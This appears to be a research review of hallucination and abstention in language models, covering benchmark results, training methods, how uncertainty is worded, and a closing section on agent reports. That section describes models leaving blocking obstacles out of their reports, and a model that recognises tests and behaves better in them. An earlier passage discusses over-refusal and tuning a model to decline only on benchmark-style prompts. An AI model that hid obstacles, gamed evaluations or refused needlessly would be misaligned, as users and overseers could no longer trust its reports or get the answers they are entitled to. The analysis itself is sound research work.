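The models' familiarity scores did not predict which of them would decline. Bielik's score followed name popularity most closely, but Bielik never declined. Gemma was the only one of the four that did, though its score hardly varied between famous and obscure names. Part of the score may reflect how natural a name looks, since a classifier that saw only the letters reached an AUROC of 0.79. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar divide among models asked about little-known names, with one group often declining and another always producing a biography.

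Brzezinka then steered Gemma along the direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar names, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. These pushes were about 39% and 13% of the size of the model's normal activity at that layer, much smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used. Random pushes of the same size ruined the text and never produced a refusal.

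These results confirm that familiarity can control whether a 2026 model declines to answer. They don't prove that familiarity normally controls this in Gemma, because the push acted on every token of the answer as well as on the question. Brzezinka didn't test whether the same push could make Bielik or Qwen3 decline.

Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time on cities. This gap suggests that tuning adds rules of its own, because it looks more like caution about biographies than a general response to missing knowledge. Yet for about 90% of the real subjects Gemma did answer questions about, its answers were mostly wrong.

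Instructions can also make a model act as if it doesn't know something it knows. In another article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers describe a prompt that led a Claude model to play a preschool child. The role strengthened an "I don't know" feature, although the model knew the answer outside the role.

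## Known and unknown facts in released chatbots

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose a model's training and sort facts into known and unknown beforehand. Outsiders studying released chatbots usually see only the replies. They can count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which partly show what each chatbot does when it lacks a fact.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The main evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that Artificial Analysis has run on new models since November 2025. Jackson and colleagues built the question set with an automated agent based on GPT-5, which drew facts from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The agent reworded or removed questions that had several possible answers or depended on one particular document. The remaining questions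 include which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and what the heating value of coal coke is to one decimal place. Usually only a specialist would know the answers, so the benchmark covers many facts that even the best models lack.

The models have no search engine or other tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and tells the model to say so clearly if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The results therefore measure how cautious a model is when the prompt encourages caution, which users' prompts seldom do.

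A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A hedged reply can count as not attempted even if it includes the right answer. In one grading example, the reply says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but names two candidates, one of them correct. Partly correct answers lower accuracy but don't count as hallucinations, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by being vague.

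With $c$ as the percentage right and $s$ as the net score (right minus wrong), the percentage wrong $i$ and the hallucination rate $h$ follow:

$$i=c-s,\qquad h=\frac{i}{100-c}$$

In the first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and about 49% wrongly. Haiku therefore had the better net score, about −6 against −10, although it answered less than half as many questions correctly. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates in Jackson and colleagues' launch announcement.

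### The revised benchmark and the latest figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original benchmark with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. It also changed the grading model to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

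In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrong, about 12%. Of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer to about 57%. At the next two reasoning settings, its accuracy was 78% and 77%, and it answered about 13% of the questions wrong at each.

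*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Carbon's accuracy was therefore at least 45%, and the net scores imply that it was at most about 65%. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64 at its three settings, so Carbon can't have scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, a net score of 64 would require an accuracy of about 65%.

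| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum reasoning) | 79% | About 12% | About 9% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | 45–65% | About 2% | 33–53% | 43–64 |

Whether Fable 5.2 or Carbon is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 gives 14 to 34 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 10 more wrong ones. If Carbon's accuracy is 65%, Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is 45%, the threshold is about 3.5 times.

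Gemini 4 Carbon was not yet an ordinary public chatbot when Google announced it on 28 October. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) reports that Google first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship. By December, Carbon at medium reasoning ranked just ahead of Argon at high reasoning, with both at about 4%. The launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were for high reasoning, so the reversal may come from the setting rather than a change in training.

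Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. This gives developers a reason to reduce wrong answers, but the hallucination rate also rises when a model stops over-refusing, and for top-scoring models this can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's results correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, equal to 1% of all questions. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80% and its hallucination rate from 57% to 60%, so the two components' combined contribution would fall from 10.04 index points to 10.00. At that level, correcting needless abstentions no longer raises a model's index score, although it still raises its net score.

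### How a small model gets a low rate

In December 2026, LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. Earlier, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on a late version of the original benchmark, at 1%, according to Jackson and colleagues.

A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly everything. Suppose a small model gets 5 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 8%. It gives 7 or 8 wrong answers and declines most of the other 87. Its net score is about −3, and about 40% of the answers it gives are right. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is seven times as high, yet about 87% of its answers are right.

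The two rates also cover different questions, because each counts only those that model failed to answer correctly. According to OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in the language, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. On most AA-Omniscience questions, a very small model is like the one that knows no Māori. Fable 5.2 probably recognises the subject of most questions it fails, and models' internal signals of knowledge are worst at detecting a missing fact about a familiar subject.

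In the 2025 results for models with downloadable weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model from Nvidia, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones. A fairer comparison of caution between a large and a small model would use only the questions that both get wrong when told to answer.

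### Two comparisons from 2025

Comparing models with similar knowledge avoids much of this difficulty, and two tests from 2025 come close to doing this. Kalai and colleagues used results from the GPT-5 system card to compare OpenAI's o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The other test is FACTS, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December. One of its four parts, FACTS Parametric, tests models on facts from Wikipedia without giving them any tools, and favours questions that simpler models get wrong. The Decoder gives the results for two larger OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The term for abstentions in FACTS is "hedging".

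| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| FACTS Parametric | o3 | About 57% | About 41% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| FACTS Parametric | GPT-5 | 55.8% | About 31% | 13.3% | 64.3% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others. In both pairs, the newer model gave slightly fewer right answers and many fewer wrong ones. Per 100 questions, it gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones on SimpleQA, and about 1 fewer right answer and 10 fewer wrong ones on FACTS.

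These counts don't directly measure over-refusal, because the newer model might have been able to answer more questions correctly than the older one but declined to. For the smaller pair, the later SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues helps to show whether this happened. GPT-5-mini declined about 63% of the questions, but instructing it to guess raised its accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. If it still correctly answered the questions it had got right before, it got only about 9% of the declined questions right. Most of its abstentions were therefore warranted, at least under any standard that requires more than a 10% chance of being correct.

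No comparable experiment is available for GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 was still far from cautious on FACTS. It answered about 31% of the questions incorrectly, more than twice as many as it declined.

### Google's models over one year

Google's models changed more than any others in these results. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro, well ahead of the previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus. Nearly all of that lead came from greater knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A month later, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model, was 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Gemini 3 Flash answered 54% of the questions correctly on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues published in early 2026, so at that hallucination rate about 42% of its replies were wrong.

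| Model | Version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 1 | About 54% | About 41% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 1 | 54% | About 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 1.1 | 45–65% | About 2% | 4% |

The version change is unlikely to explain this fall. Questions that nearly every model answers correctly contribute little to the hallucination rate, so removing them should have barely changed it. The new questions and grading model could have had some effect, but hardly one of more than 80 points.

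Greater knowledge can't explain most of the difference in wrong answers either. Even if Carbon's accuracy is 65%, a model that failed in the same way as Gemini 3 Flash would have answered about 32% of the questions wrong, but Carbon answered only about 2% wrong. It must have declined or answered only partly where the older models guessed.

By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro had more factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was no more cautious. Google DeepMind reported 35% fewer errors on FACTS Parametric and a rise in accuracy from 54.5% to 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a related test of short factual answers. On AA-Omniscience, however, the new model was just as likely to guess when it lacked the fact, so knowledge and caution can change separately from one generation to the next.

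Part of the later improvement may be specific to this kind of test. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, they published 600 of its questions to help laboratories develop more reliable models. A developer could train a model to decline whenever it is asked for a short answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Its hallucination rate on the benchmark would fall even if it still guessed in ordinary conversation. The scores don't rule this out for Carbon or any other model that has improved since 2025.

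### What developers disclose about the training

None of these figures shows which stage of training is responsible. A newer model may have a larger network and different pretraining text, and may reason for longer before it answers. Its developers may have added "I don't know" demonstrations, told raters to reward honest doubt, or penalized wrong answers to questions with known answers. Any of these changes could increase abstentions, and a new release usually combines several.

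TechRadar suggested that models give confident wrong answers partly because reward models don't typically score them below blank responses. The experiments on reward models make this plausible, but the article offers no evidence that it happened with Gemini 3 Flash. Rewarding only correct answers could have the same result, as could training on demonstrations that contain facts the model hadn't learned.

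Google's own documents provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Google used reinforcement learning to tune Gemini 3.1 Pro on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. That list doesn't show whether an abstention earned more than a wrong answer, a difference on which the answering threshold depends. The model card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for further details. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has only about one page on model training, in a chapter on safety and security mitigations, which is too little space for results from each stage. An account of how Argon learned to decline would be especially useful because it has almost the same low hallucination rate as Carbon.

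OpenAI has disclosed that gpt-5-thinking-mini admits uncertainty much more often than o4-mini, but its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues doesn't explain which part of the training caused the difference. The summary cites the company's Model Spec, which favors admitting uncertainty over giving confident information that may be wrong. Human feedback may have contributed to the difference, but so may a reward that penalized errors.

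The differences between developers are equally hard to attribute. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus answered almost as many questions correctly as Grok 4 and GPT-5 but had a much lower hallucination rate, at 48%. The small difference in knowledge can't explain the gap in caution. The cause must be something else in the models' training or reasoning, possibly Anthropic's preference data, demonstrations, rewards or some combination of these.

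OLMo 3 is a partial exception because its developers published a version from each stage of tuning. Most of the increase in abstention that Becker and colleagues found came with the preference stage. But that stage started from a model that SFT had already shaped, and the stage with verifiable rewards started from the result of both. Comparing the versions therefore shows what each stage added to the earlier ones, but not what it would have done alone or in a different order.

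### A controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers would have to start from one pretrained model and one set of demonstrations, so that knowledge, size and starting habits were the same. They would then tune several copies:

| Copy | Training after SFT |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | RLHF, with raters told only to choose the better answer |
| 3 | RLHF, with raters told to reward doubt only where the model is likely to be wrong |
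| 4 | Checked rewards, correctness only |
| 5 | Checked rewards, with a penalty for wrong answers |

All copies after the first would need the same prompts and the same amount of training. Comparing copies 2 and 3 would isolate the effect of the raters' instructions, and comparing copies 4 and 5 would isolate the effect of the penalty. The difference between copies 3 and 5 would indicate how much is lost when answers are judged by people rather than by a program that can identify the correct ones.

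Researchers would have to ask each copy the same questions in three rounds. In the first, they would ask each question several times and tell the copy to guess, to find out which facts it knew after tuning. In the second, they would allow it to decline, and in the third, they would not mention declining. Counting right, wrong and declined replies separately for known and unknown facts would show whether a more cautious copy had learned to recognise what it doesn't know or had only become more reluctant to answer. The third round would help to detect caution that depends on the wording of a benchmark prompt.

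A set of 3,000 questions, the size of the current AA-Omniscience, would be large enough for most of this. If a copy declines about half of them, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of three points between two copies is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. Repeating reinforcement learning with the same settings can also give different results, so each copy would need several training runs. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with at least one larger model, because a result from a small model may not hold for one that has learned far more facts.

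Developers of leading models could supply part of this evidence with little effort. A company that tunes a model in stages normally has the intermediate versions, and it could publish each version's share of right, wrong and declined answers without releasing the models.

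## Where learned caution fails to carry over

Researchers have mostly trained and tested caution on short questions with one right answer. A model that learns to decline such questions keeps some of the habit on new subjects, but ordinary use differs in more than subject. People ask chatbots for long explanations, follow up on replies, ask questions that contain mistakes, and give chatbots tasks. These situations often call for more than a choice between answering and saying "I don't know."

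### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, and a model is much more likely to be right about some than others. Suppose it drafts a biography with ten claims. It has a 95% chance of being right about each of the first four, 70% for each of the next three and 30% for each of the last three. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is below 1%. A model that treated the biography as a single answer would therefore decline to give it at almost any confidence threshold, even though an average of 6.8 claims would be true.

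| Response | True claims stated flatly | False claims stated flatly | Claims marked as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| State all ten claims | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Leave out the last three | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mark the last three as doubtful | 5.9 | 1.1 | 3 (0.9 true, 2.1 false) |
| Decline to write the biography | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answering threshold works better when the model applies it to each claim. The scores that Kang and colleagues' checker gave to claims in biographies imply a threshold of 60%, so the model would keep the first seven claims and leave out the rest.

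Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning doesn't make models more accurate and often makes them state more falsehoods. They then changed both stages to take factual accuracy into account. For the second stage, they used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The resulting models answered more factually and still followed instructions.

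A rater's ranking applies to a whole answer, so it doesn't show which claims in a long answer are false. If a rater prefers a biography with 17 true claims and 3 false ones to a worse biography, training makes the false claims more likely along with the true ones. Over many comparisons the errors could average out, but only if raters notice them. A check of each claim, the signal that Kang and colleagues and Becker and colleagues both used, would therefore help more than additional rankings of the same kind.

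Another approach keeps the doubtful claims and marks them. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a model to write long answers that help readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. A reward for good forecasts also rewards honest wording. For example, if the reader adopts the model's stated confidence $c$, the claim has a chance $p$ of being true, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the truth, the expected reward is

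$$p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c)$$

As with the RLCR reward, this is highest when $c=p$.

Collecting human forecasts during training would have been expensive, so the researchers used cheaper substitutes. The trained model still improved the calibration of real people's forecasts, and its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of strong models tuned for factual accuracy with reinforcement learning. The benefit carried over to scientific questions and, in a test with simulated readers, to biographies, which the model hadn't trained on. It transferred better than the effects of most "I don't know" training, perhaps because the reward depended on what a reader could conclude from the text, not on whether the model used a particular phrase.

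### Conversations of several turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested long answers and follow-up questions together. It used 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each reply, another language model read the conversation and asked a natural follow-up question, until the conversation reached three turns. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

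For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge split the replies into claims, looked up the cited sources and read their full text where it could. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or if the source didn't support the details. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper says the test's answers shouldn't change over time. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions, and a single one made the whole reply fail.

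The table shows failure rates for two leading models of late 2025, averaged over the three turns.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: without → with web search | Claude Opus 4.5: without → with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
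| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

These rates overstate how often the models said something false, because a true claim with a wrong citation also counts as a failure. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

On research questions, web search cut GPT-5.2's wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims. For Opus 4.5, wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. Some of the remaining problem arose because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. The models often supplied details anyway and attached a genuine citation, which makes an unsupported claim look checked. A cautious model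 would have claimed only what the search results showed, or told the user that it hadn't read the paper.

On the three subjects with citations, failures became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues think this happens because earlier mistakes remain in the conversation and the model builds on them. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later. This is direct evidence that errors carry over, but carried-over errors may not explain the whole increase, because follow-up questions can also be harder than opening ones. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation as broad requests narrowed to fixing a particular function.

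Letting models reason before answering gave mixed results. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a large amount. Opus 4.5 failed on about 45% at every setting, while the number of different sources cited in its sampled claims rose from 734 to 1,073. Longer and more detailed replies give a model more opportunities to be wrong, even when its failure rate per claim doesn't change.

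Demonstrations and ratings of whole conversations could teach a model to revisit its earlier replies, but only if the model made a mistake in some of those conversations. If the earlier replies in the training data are nearly always right, the model is unlikely to learn to doubt them. Someone must also find the mistake, because a rater who missed it in the first turn may prefer a third reply that is consistent with it to one that retracts it. Checking claims against sources at every turn would avoid this.

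### Questions with false premises

Some questions contain a mistake that the model should correct. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT hedged on the reason but accepted that it was important. "I don't know" would have been little better, since it would also have left the mistake uncorrected.

Models do fairly well with questions that assume some invented thing exists. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about fictitious artworks and research papers, and used the same templates for real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. The models abstained more often on the invented items and made things up more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure one often leaves just enough to make a guess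 worthwhile. This agrees with the finding that models' internal signals respond more to familiarity than to knowledge.

A mistake about something familiar is harder to catch because nothing in the question looks strange. The British consumer organisation Which? tested several AI tools on everyday questions, including one about ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The question deliberately gave the allowance as £25,000, when the real limit was £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure and gave confident guidance that could have led someone to break the tax rules. This is only one question, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

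Models do much better when the mistake concerns a document they can read. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked for figures missing from a long document and measured how well models resisted inventing evidence for them. In the August 2026 results on 204 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% when it worked as an agent. These scores measure only one side of the skill, because a model that reported every figure as missing would also do well. The task is also easier than the ISA question in one respect, since the model can check whether a figure is missing by reading the document.

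Ordinary human feedback could probably teach a model to correct absurd premises, because any rater can see that nobody needs to eat socks. Plausible false premises need a different training signal, because a rater who believes in the £25,000 allowance will prefer the answer that accepts it. Rewarding right answers doesn't help if the reference answer accepts the premise, because a correction is then marked wrong. Developers would need questions with deliberate errors, paired with reference answers that correct them, and similar questions with no errors. Without the error-free questions, a model could get a perfect score by disputing everything.

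### Words that don't match the model's confidence

A model may have a useful signal of doubt and still not express it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of this mismatch. It compares how decisive the wording of each claim sounds, $d_i$, with the model's own confidence in the claim, $c_i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For an answer with $n$ claims, the score is

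$$F=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert d_i-c_i\rvert$$

Confidence here means consistency. If the model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, its confidence in either is about 0.5.

| Repeated answers | Wording of the reply | Decisiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 half the time, other years otherwise | "The bridge opened in 1911" | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1911 half the time, other years otherwise | "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1911" | 0.5 | 1 |
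| Canberra every time | "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same wrong architect every time | The architect's name, stated flatly | 1 | 1 |

The decisiveness values in this example are illustrative. The third row shows that the measure penalizes needless hedging as well as false confidence. The last row shows that faithful wording doesn't guarantee calibration, since a model that always makes the same mistake gets a perfect score for stating it without hedging.

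Yona and colleagues tested a range of tuned chatbots on factual questions and found that they conveyed their uncertainty poorly. *MetaFaith* (2025) extended the work to more ways of prompting. It sorts answers into ten bands of confidence, so a model can't score well just by being sure of most answers and always sounding sure. It also separately compares confidence with accuracy, which shows whether a model needs only better wording or first needs a better estimate of its confidence.

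If only the wording is at fault, the model's own answers can provide the training signal. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled answers from chatbots, added hedges that matched how much the answers varied, and fine-tuned the chatbots on the result. For example, the method would add a hedge to a date for a bridge that appeared in half the samples, but not to a capital city that appeared in all of them. It aims to change the wording without changing how often the model gives each answer. It also worked when confidence was expressed as a number.

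This signal differs from rater preference because raters see one or two answers and can't tell how much the others would have varied. Collecting more of their choices wouldn't give them that information. But like An and Xu's "sure" and "unsure" rewards, the signal can't correct consistent mistakes.

Users notice that a chatbot should have expressed doubt when they ask the same question again and get a different answer. Suppose a model gives the bridge's opening year as 1911 half the time, 1912 30% of the time and 1913 the rest. The chance that it gives different years on two days is 62%, yet both replies may sound certain. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for such inconsistencies by asking several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers by hand. Many were reliable, and no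 chatbot repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, however, Full Fact found clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

A chatbot whose answer changes from one day to the next wasn't necessarily unsure, because its developer may have updated it or its search results may have changed. The report also describes two problems that have little to do with the model's confidence. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. A model can repeat an old figure consistently because the figure was correct when the training text was written. Training on the model's own samples would then teach it to state the figure without hedging. For facts that change, the model needs to compare its information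 with the date or a current source. Raters who know the rules could teach it to add that they differ between Scotland and England.

### What readers do with a hedge

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if the reader acts on it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and hedges on 15 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A reader who looks up all 25 hedged answers catches 15 errors, while a reader who looks up one in five of them catches about 3.

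In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal confidence with people's beliefs about its answers. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants estimated its accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

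The form of the hedge matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them a fictional AI search engine to help. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

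Expressing doubt in the first person seems to help readers most, but reward models give it lower scores, so collecting more preferences of the usual kind could make hedges less useful. A better signal would be whether people reach the right conclusion after reading the answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* uses a similar reward.

Better wording won't stop every reader from following wrong advice. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, on why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. Some overlook the signs of an error, and others believe the system's judgement is better than their own. A clearer hedge might help the first group, but the second may read it and still follow the advice.

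### Unreported obstacles in agent work

When a chatbot works as an agent, it carries out a task with tools such as a search engine or a code editor and then reports what it did. A careful report includes problems such as a missing file or a test that wouldn't run. Reporting such problems differs from admitting ignorance of a fact, because the evidence is usually in the record of the work. The model may still leave out an error message that appears in that record.

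OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

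OpenAI treats the behaviour as a possible form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it under the heading "Blocker Deception". An update from the month before, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a test of the same name alongside one called "Broken Search Tool". The omissions alone don't show an intention to deceive, since a model may simply have learned to write reports that describe finished work, but the result for the user is the same either way.

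The size of the increase is less clear. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report from the news site The New Stack that Astra is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline gives no comparison. Doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% of tasks or from 20% to 40%.

The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't always do so by default. Similarly, earlier experiments found that models decline factual questions more often when the prompt allows it. Instructions are easy to add, but they protect only people who use a product that includes them. To change the default, developers would have to change the training, where the incentives resemble those that encourage guessing.

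Suppose a report of success earns 1 if nobody notices a hidden obstacle and costs $w$ if somebody does, while an honest report of the obstacle earns $a$. If graders catch a share $d$ of the omissions, honesty earns more on average when

$$(1-d)-dw<a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d>\frac{1-a}{1+w}$$

If the penalty $w$ is 1 and an honest report earns no credit, graders have to catch more than half of the omissions. They need to catch only more than a quarter if an honest report earns half credit, or if it earns no credit but the penalty is raised to 3.

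Graders who read only the final report will catch few omissions, so more of their feedback could make the problem worse by rewarding reports that sound complete. A grader who also has the record of the work can compare the two, and a program could do much of this automatically, such as by checking whether the report mentions each failed command. Unreported obstacles are therefore easier to train against than false claims about obscure facts, which a grader needs outside knowledge to catch. Developers would also have to discourage reports that list every trivial error, because readers can miss the important ones.

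Measuring progress may be harder than providing the training signal. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that reports obstacles more fully in tests than in ordinary work would look more careful than it is, so developers also need to compare its reports with records from real use.
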